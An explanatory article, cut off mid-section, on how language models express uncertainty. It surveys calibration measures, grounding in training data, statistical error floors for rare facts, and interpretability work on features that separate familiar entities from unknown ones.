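# How language models express uncertainty, and whether they can tell a familiar case from a guess

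## Being probably right and having good grounds are different things

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask factual questions of assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. One answer may repeat a fact that appeared thousands of times in the text the model learned from, while another has almost no basis, and both can sound equally confident.

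Research on uncertainty in language models mostly studies how likely an answer is to be right. A second property is *grounding*, which is how much relevant material supports the answer, either in the model's training or in the text it is given. The two can differ because even a well-grounded answer can be false, and a model can also give a true answer with no support.

### How a language model produces an answer

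Developers make an assistant in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they run the model over text that now amounts to trillions of *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training rewards predicting a common false sentence as much as predicting a true one. A model gets facts right largely because they are stated correctly in the text it learns from.

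*Post-training* covers the later stages that turn this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations, then reward it for responses that people or automated graders prefer. These stages shape how the model answers, including whether it ever replies that it doesn't know.

When a question arrives, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply y to a question x is therefore a product:

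p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a reply has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.72, which is the probability of that exact wording rather than of the fact it states. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that a question about the capital of Germany has many equivalent correct replies. The probability of a correct answer is therefore split among wordings such as "Berlin" and "It is Berlin", although a reader would want the total.

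### Recall, derivation and guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom get facts wrong when those facts appear in many documents, as Albert Einstein's birthday does. A reply that repeats or closely follows cases from training is a *precedent-based answer*.

A *guess* is an answer with neither a close precedent nor a reliable derivation behind it. The same paper opens with an example. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was prompted to give the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, only if it knew the date. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

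A *derived answer* is one the model works out for a new case, using a method it has learned. For example, there are about 8,000 trillion pairs of eight-digit numbers but only some trillions of tokens in a training set, so nearly all of the pairs' products are absent from the training text. Yet the frontier models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of algebra and arithmetic, stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to that length. Recall can't explain this, and neither can luck, since a random fifteen- or sixteen-digit guess would almost never be right.

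*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that recall and derivation draw on training data differently. The researchers used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a sample of 5 million documents from the pretraining data. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, they estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's reply. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the sample. The influential documents for those questions tended to show the procedure, such as a formula or code for finding the slope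 of a line, and a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. The models already got these tasks right at least 80% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about derivation near the edge of a model's ability.

A model can therefore answer a question it has never met without guessing, if the answer follows from a pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody could work out from the rest of the training data, from systematic ones such as arithmetic. Their statistical argument that pretrained models will inevitably make errors applies to arbitrary facts that tend to appear once in training, but gives no reason to expect inevitable errors in arithmetic.

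Derivations can fail, though, partly or completely. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the smaller models collapsed at four-digit multiplication and every model failed at fifteen digits. The wrong answers still have some structure. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small, pretrained-only models on 16,991 multiplication problems. In the small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end of the product usually matched the correct digits in being odd or even. Errors further left were more often off by one, as when a person forgets to carry. An answer from such an unreliable method counts as a guess by the definition above, but it differs from an invented birthday because part of the working is sound.

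How a model works out an answer can also matter more than the information it has. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, even though the question contained the word. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

### Calibration and discrimination

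A model's confidence is usually judged by its *calibration*, meaning how closely the confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, seven in ten of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. The confidence may come from the token probabilities, or the model may state it in words or as a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

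The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

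Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be useless. The imaginary model above was right 140 times out of 200. If it had attached 70% to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but a reader couldn't have told which answers were more likely to be right. ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say researchers rarely justify that choice.

*Discrimination* is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the worked example, 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones make 8,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,200 of them and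 the two tie in 4,000, so the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62. If the model gave every answer 70% confidence, the AUROC would be 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it would stay at 0.62 if the model lowered its 90% answers to 80%, even though that change would bring the ECE to zero.

Both measures need just a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. Grounding enters neither of them.

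### What a single number leaves out

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If you know the coin is fair, no further study would improve that forecast. A model asked whether an obscure person was born in Norway or Sweden may also assign 50% to each, but because it has no information about that person. Over many such questions, both kinds of forecast would be right half the time, and a calibration test would score them the same. But the coin forecast rests on full knowledge and the birthplace forecast on ignorance, which the model could fix by looking up the answer.

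The economist John Maynard Keynes called this second dimension the *weight* of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence, while probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He illustrates this with two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers. The other holds them in unknown proportions, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the one with known proportions.

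Keynes insisted that an argument of high weight is not "more likely to be right". Each probability is correct given its own evidence, and drawing a white ball from the second urn would not show that one half had been a mistake. He was much less sure that weight mattered in practice. He accepted that someone who knows little should often learn more before acting, but he found no principle for deciding when to stop.

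A modern example with coins answers some of that doubt. An observer who starts by treating every rate of heads as equally likely should, after k heads in n tosses, put the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The weight of evidence therefore affects how far a belief should shift in response to new evidence, which a forecaster, or a model in a long conversation, needs to get right.

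Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this to measure weight in nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model evidence about a coin, showed it new tosses, and used the shift in its estimate to calculate how many observations its earlier belief had been worth. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses are worth 64 observations whether they arrive as a full record or as a summary of the counts. Across the nine models, they were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary, and larger models came no closer to 64. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the tosses were worth between 58 and 67 in either form. The experiment shows that a model can give a reasonable estimate without a stable record of how much evidence produced it, but it does not measure support from training data, because the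 evidence was in the prompt.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers more often draw a related distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness or variety in the thing itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More information can remove only the epistemic kind. The coin is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, and the birthplace is an example of epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) give two examples for text prediction in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" could continue in many natural ways, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over them.

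Token probabilities are hard to read as doubt, because a model may spread them out when it lacks a fact or merely when a sentence could begin in several ways. Researchers nevertheless disagree about whether it is useful to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops the distinction, arguing that the line is often unclear, that many applications don't need it, and that researchers compute the underlying quantities in the same way for both. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the distinction too crude for language models, though a useful foundation. The objection that the line is unclear has some force. If a user asks when "the war" ended, the uncertainty is irreducible for a model that must answer at once, but a model that may ask which war can remove it. The objection that the distinction is unnecessary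 is less convincing when someone has to decide whether to check an answer, because checking helps only with epistemic uncertainty.

The split also doesn't measure Keynes's weight. A model may be at 50% on a scientific hypothesis because it has seen strong studies on both sides, or because it has seen nothing at all. More research could settle either case, so the uncertainty is epistemic in both, but the weights are very different. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches for surprising scientific findings. To account for this difference, the system asks a language model for its belief repeatedly and allows it to reply "cannot comment" as well as "uncertain". The replies yield a curve over possible probabilities, whose centre reflects the balance of evidence and whose narrowness reflects the amount. This method doesn't itself establish whether the model picks "cannot comment"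 in the right cases. Some scales for human experts also report likelihood and confidence separately.

### Four combinations of grounding and truth

Grounding comes in degrees, but dividing it into strong and weak is enough to show where the trouble lies.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong grounding** | Einstein's birthday | An outdated fact or a widely repeated error |
| **Weak grounding** | A birthday guessed by luck | The three invented dates for Kalai |

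One number can't measure both how well supported an answer is and whether it is true, because some answers are well supported but false and others are true but poorly supported. It could do both only if every answer fell in the top left or bottom right cell.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer with strong grounding. A model trained before 2023 and asked which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, the club he joined that year, because its training text repeatedly supported Paris Saint-Germain. Popular misconceptions are similar, because models reproduce errors that are common in their training data. Even a perfect measure of grounding would give such answers a high score. Asking again is unlikely to help either, because a well-learned error will tend to come back the same, unlike the invented birthdays, which changed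 with every attempt. A closely related error is the *associated hallucination*, a false answer that comes from a strong learned link to the subject of the question.

Answers that are right but poorly grounded cause trouble mainly in measurement. If a model has no basis for answering 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and guesses, it will get about 100 right. A researcher who labels answers only as right or wrong will group those 100 with the answers the model had good reason to give, and a confidence score fitted to those labels will count some guesses as knowledge. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, as Kalai and colleagues observe, because they award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

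The same two cells explain a disagreement over what "hallucination" means. Some researchers use it for plausible falsehoods, and others use it for output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues' proof covers both meanings because they assume error-free training data, in which a false statement has no support. Real training data contains errors and goes out of date, so the Messi answer is a hallucination only under the first definition. The lucky birthday is a hallucination only under the second.

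## How much the training data supports an answer

To judge how well grounded an answer is, someone has to check the training text and decide what counts as support. The text may contain the same question word for word, the same fact in other words, only the same name, or only the method for working out the answer. The table shows these possibilities for one question.

| What the training text contains | Example for "In what city was Dante born?" | How researchers measure it |
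|---|---|---|
| The same text | The question and its answer, word for word | Searching for identical strings |
| A paraphrase | "Dante's birthplace was Florence" | Distance between numerical representations of the texts |
| The same fact | Any document that puts Dante's birth in Florence | Counting documents that name both Dante and Florence |
| The same entity | Any document about Dante | Counting mentions, or Wikipedia page views |
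| The same method | Examples of inferring a birthplace from details of a life | Estimating each document's influence on the answer |

### Identical text

The clearest sign that an answer has a precedent is that the same string of words appears in the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds the parts of a reply that occur word for word in the training text of the institute's OLMo models, which is public and runs to trillions of tokens. The tool keeps the long and unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them. This takes seconds because the institute has sorted every position in the text by the words that follow it, so software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

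A match between a reply and the training text gives the reader a document to check, but the matching sentence may be false, or the document may have had little influence on the reply. An invented birthday can combine a name and a date that each occur in the training text, though never together. A model may also state a well-documented fact in new words and produce no long match.

### Density of similar text

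*Training-data density* allows for differences in wording. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, estimated how much training text lies near a test question and asked whether this predicts how well a model does on it. They used a small neural network to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then computed a kernel density estimate at the question's embedding, q:

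density(q) = (1/n) × Σ Kₕ(xᵢ, q)

The xᵢ are the embeddings of the n training texts. The kernel K is largest when two points coincide and shrinks as they move apart. With a Gaussian kernel, a text at distance d contributes in proportion to exp(−d² / 2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how near a text must be to contribute much. At h = 0.1, a text at distance 0.1 contributes 61% as much as an exact copy, and a text at distance 0.5 contributes almost nothing. At h = 0.5, the text at distance 0.5 contributes 61% as much as an exact copy.

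The researchers tested whether density matters by changing it. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo write three paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned (trained further) the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 100,000 other exam questions. The training data also included up to three paraphrases of each MMLU question, with or without an exact copy of the original.

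Density and accuracy both rose for the leaked questions, and an exact copy raised density enough to set those questions clearly apart from the rest. The regression coefficients imply that an exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9, which would raise a 70% chance to 81%, and that three paraphrases multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

Density also predicted accuracy and *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The perplexity result is more reliable. The estimated effect of density on accuracy is more than 16,000 times its standard error, which is hard to believe given that the same ratio for an exact copy is about 8.

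The researchers learned much less from ordinary variation in density. They split the training corpus of Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, into 3.5 billion overlapping segments of 50 words and found the 1,000 nearest segments to each test text. For random passages from the corpus, perplexity fell as the density of these neighbours rose. For the MMLU questions, perplexity didn't fall with density, although the perplexity of the correct answers fell slightly. When the researchers measured density against a random sample of the corpus instead, the trend for the random passages weakly reversed. They suggest that a text slightly closer to the corpus as a whole has no especially close neighbours.

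Although this kind of density detects near copies well, it is therefore a poor measure of support for ordinary answers, at least in these two models from 2023. An embedding also represents a text's topic, and a text about Dante's birth may not state where he was born.

### Rarely mentioned facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, came closer to counting how often a fact appears in training text. They used software to find the people, places and other entities named in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they counted the documents that named both the main entity in the question and the answer. The counts are rough because a document can name both without answering the question. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% had enough information to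 answer the question and another 27% had something relevant.

Even so, the counts correlated closely with accuracy. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. On a second question set, people who could see the relevant Wikipedia pages did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that had had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had had few, which the first model already answered badly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only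 slightly worse overall.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They measured an entity's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular entities.

The pattern holds in newer models, though where "rare" begins depends on the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of published works to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system checked the references against bibliographic databases and scored them. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references followed

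quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. In a simpler straight-line fit, a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher. A Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher. S is only a stand-in for training text, however, and a topic with more works also has more facts to learn.

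*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often an entity appears in the training data under any name from how often it appears under the particular name used in the question. In Pythia-12B, both frequencies correlated positively with accuracy, but the correlation was stronger for the entity's overall frequency. When a question uses an unusual name for a famous person, the model can therefore draw on much of what it learned under the usual one.

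*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studies models further pretrained on updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the entity had appeared in the original pretraining. Gains for rare entities were small and brief, and the models never learned some of the updates about them. Gains for common entities also faded with more training.

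One recent result seems to conflict with this. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied why models fail to correct wrong answers after receiving good feedback. On PopQA, the question set that Mallen and colleagues built, they found no clear link between Llama 3.3's performance and the frequency of the answer's words, and no consistent pattern with page views.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. The experiment used one model and a tenth of PopQA, and it tracked accuracy over up to ten rounds of feedback. How often an answer's words appear is also a weak measure of support, since "Florence" is common in text that has nothing to do with Dante. Kandpal and colleagues had found that counts of the question's entity alone, or of the answer alone, no longer predicted accuracy when fewer than five documents named both. Jiang and colleagues themselves caution that surface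 frequency may miss much of what makes a model familiar with something.

A model that gives a wrong answer about a rare fact may still have learned that fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the most and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. It reports that frontier models had stored the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but were much less likely to recall the stored rare facts without a reasoning step. If so, a model can fail to recall what it learned, and its accuracy understates how much the training data supports an answer.

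### Facts that appear exactly once

Counts can't describe facts that never made it into the training data, but statistics can estimate how common they are. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose a corpus holds N statements of people's birthdays, drawn independently, and each statement has probability p of being about a given person. The chance that none of the N statements is about that person is (1 − p)ᴺ. Summing over everyone, the probability that the next statement is about somebody new is, on average,

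M = Σ p (1 − p)ᴺ

The chance that exactly one statement is about a given person is N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding these chances up gives the expected number of *singletons*, the people who appear once. Dividing by N turns that into the expected share of statements that are singletons:

G = Σ p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

If 20% of the statements in the training data are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further statements drawn from the same source will be about people who don't appear in the training data at all. The expected values of these two shares differ by at most 1/N, where N is the number of statements in the training data.

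Kalai and colleagues use this to set a floor under the error rate of a *base model*, one that has been through pretraining only. Asked about a person missing from the corpus, the model can only pick a date, and it will nearly always be wrong. It won't often escape by replying "I don't know", because pretraining teaches it to say so about as often as its training text does. The theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

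error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which for birthdays is 364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution each give to the replies the model rates above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

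With 20% singletons, 100 million statements and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. With only a million statements, it drops to about 8%. The simpler claim that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors is therefore an approximation for very large corpora.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose 1,000 statements include 200 about people who appear only once and 800 about 40 celebrities. The singleton share is 20%, even though 200 of the 240 people appear only once. The floor likewise applies when questions cover subjects in the same proportions as the training text. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

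The theorem makes several other assumptions:

- The answers are random and independent, so no pattern helps. A birthplace that the model could infer from a surname would break this assumption.
- Every training statement is true, and each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either condition fails.
- The model stays close to calibrated. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Post-training can push a model in that direction, so the floor doesn't bind finished assistants.

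A calibrated model can come close to this minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues describe one whose error rate is almost exactly the share of singletons, but it remembers every fact that appears even once in its training data. BLOOM, by contrast, wrongly answered three quarters of the trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data. The minimum is also an average over many questions, so it can't be used to tell which particular answers are guesses.

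### Leaving the range of the training data

A warning about a particular case was the aim of Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*. They proposed that regulations should require AI models to report, for every decision, whether the case lay outside the range of the training data and in which respects. Their test uses the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. A new point x is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points:

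x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

If x is outside the hull, an optimisation program finds the nearest point in the hull. The difference between that point and x shows how far outside x is and on which features.

Checking whether a case lies inside the convex hull of the training data can catch gaps that checking one feature at a time would miss. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) imagine medical training data that covers patients aged 25 to 60, but Hispanic patients only from 30 to 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 lies outside the hull, even though the data includes 50-year-olds and Hispanic patients. In real datasets, Yousefzadeh and Cao found that about half of the test cases were outside the hull for a standard set of income records, and about 15% for a set of more than a million veterans' health records.

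The main objection is that in high dimensions almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, draw on a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. For large d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 10⁵⁵ for the 384-dimensional embeddings in *LMD3*, whose corpus had 3.5 billion segments.

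Real images show a similar pattern. Balestriero and colleagues kept only some dimensions of the embeddings that a trained network computes for ImageNet, a large photo collection. With ten dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30, only 1% did. The same kind of network classifies many images outside the hull correctly, so being outside it doesn't indicate that the network will fail.

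Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that many applications use only 10 to 50 features, and that people should know about extrapolation even where it does no harm. This is a fair defence for loan or medical decisions based on a short form, but it doesn't help with a language model, where a warning about extrapolation would accompany nearly every answer.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and found that eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. But being inside the hull was a weak predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly, and closeness to training images was a better one.

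That makes sense because a hull can be empty in the middle. If the training data covers only people in their twenties and seventies, a 50-year-old falls inside the hull but has no similar case nearby. Local density handles this example better, so it is the more promising basis for a warning, despite its weak results on ordinary questions.

### Answers with no single precedent

All of these measures look for training text that resembles the question or contains the answer. Derived answers often have no such text behind them, as Ruis and colleagues found when they traced mathematical answers to documents showing a procedure. Their way of estimating influence helps to explain how a document can support an answer it doesn't contain. In simplified form, the influence of a document D on a reply y to a question x is

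influence ≈ ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(D)

Each ∇ term is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters would most increase the probability of a text, and H adjusts for how sensitive the training penalty is to changes in each direction. A document has positive influence if learning it changes the parameters in a way that also makes the reply more likely. A worked example of finding the slope of one line can have positive influence on a reply about another line's slope, because both use the same steps.

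Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents tended to influence the mathematical answers less than the factual ones. Support for a derived answer thus comes from many documents that each contribute a little, so no single one could be cited for it.

String searches and density estimates are of limited use for arithmetic. A string search on a correct eight-digit product will usually find nothing, just as it would for an invented number. Density should be high around any multiplication problem, because the training text contains many similar ones. But it would be high for both three-digit and fifteen-digit problems, and models are reliable only on the short ones.

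A document's subject is also a poor guide to which questions it helps a model answer. In a further test for *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed one broad subject at a time from the fine-tuning data. The effects were small and inconsistent, though removing mathematics had an outsize effect on the biology questions. They call the test inconclusive, but it gives no reason to think that the training text a model needs for a question always comes from that question's subject.

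When a model derives an answer by applying a method, testing it on problems of the same size and kind is more useful than counting precedents in the training data, because the tests directly measure how reliably it carries out the method.

### Models with closed training data

String search and density estimates need the training text, and influence estimates need the model's parameters as well. The developers of a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude could run all of them, but outsiders can't. Outsiders can't run them on Llama 3.3 either, because Meta has released the model's parameters but not its training text. In 2024, Kirchenbauer and colleagues described full access to the training data of new models as increasingly rare, and argued that developers should release enough detail for others to reconstruct it.

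People who can't see a model's training data can still estimate which facts are common in it, using Wikipedia page views or counts from a public corpus. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public corpora. The rankings were similar, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. They used one of these corpora to estimate counts for GPT-3, whose training data isn't public, but put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain.

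Estimates of training-data support based on a public corpus work best for well-known facts, where the answer is least in doubt. For an obscure person, the model's only basis for giving a birthday may be a single obituary, and researchers can't tell from a public corpus whether the developer's data included it.

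## What the internal state records is closer to familiarity than to truth

Training affects a model's parameters, so researchers who can't search the training text can study the model's internals instead. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the *hidden state*. A mechanism called *attention* copies information between tokens, so the hidden state at the end of "The birth date of Ada Lovelace is" can contain facts about Lovelace that earlier layers retrieved at the tokens of her name.

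Hidden states differ between familiar cases and guesses. Most of the evidence so far is for a signal of whether the model has encountered the subject of a question before, which does not show that its answer is true.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

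To read the hidden states they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the aⱼ are zero. Researchers call these directions *features*, and many of them match something a person can name. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones. The features that best separated known from unknown entities did so for all four kinds of entity and were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while another was active on the real versions of those names.

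The researchers also changed a feature's strength by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist, but on average it lowered the refusal rate only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoder had learned these features from the base model, so they existed before anyone trained the model to refuse. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to the existing distinction between known and unknown entities.

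The features also affect recall. Some parts of the attention mechanism retrieve facts about an entity. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these parts attend less to the entity's name, even when the entity was very familiar to the model.

This experiment can't separate having seen a name from knowing facts about it, because Ferrando and colleagues used the model's correct answers to decide which entities it knew and left out the cases in between. They searched separately for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73 in a small chat model. On ordinary text, that feature is active where a writer says that something, such as the cause of a fire, has not been disclosed.

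### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Any question to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology. Features for well-known people and topics suppress these "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but it declined to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess.

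The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, appeared in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread and includes some less clear-cut results. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be large, relative to the features' normal values, to have an interesting effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The same caution applies to the Gemma experiments, where the added direction was about twice as long as the hidden state.

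The mechanism suggests why a half-familiar name is risky. If the model has often seen a name, the known-entity features become active and suppress the refusal, even if the model lacks the fact the user wants. It then produces the most plausible continuation. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. They also asked about Josh Batson, another researcher. Because he is less well known, the refusal stayed in place, and the model said it couldn't name a paper with confidence. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a family of Polish models, which recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it.

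Something other than the name, such as a recent date, can also prompt a refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. Of these, 153 were about obscure facts from before the end of the model's training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. The model refused none of these 153 questions and got about two thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions named a year.

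Kazei then pushed the hidden state in the direction that separates refusals from invented answers. Most of the invented answers now began like refusals, but only about a third became real refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls whether the model attempts an answer but has little effect on whether it has a correct one to give.

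### Two kinds of wrong answer

If internal signals respond mainly to familiarity, they should miss errors about familiar subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That link could help a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It could also lead the model to say that Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, an error called an *associated hallucination*. If a model says that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the error is an *unassociated hallucination*, because the model had no such link to follow.

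The experiment itself used 12,293 questions about people, each asking for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues put them to two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and sorted the wrong answers by how far they depended on the person's name. To measure this, they blocked attention to the name and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. Their measure of the change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

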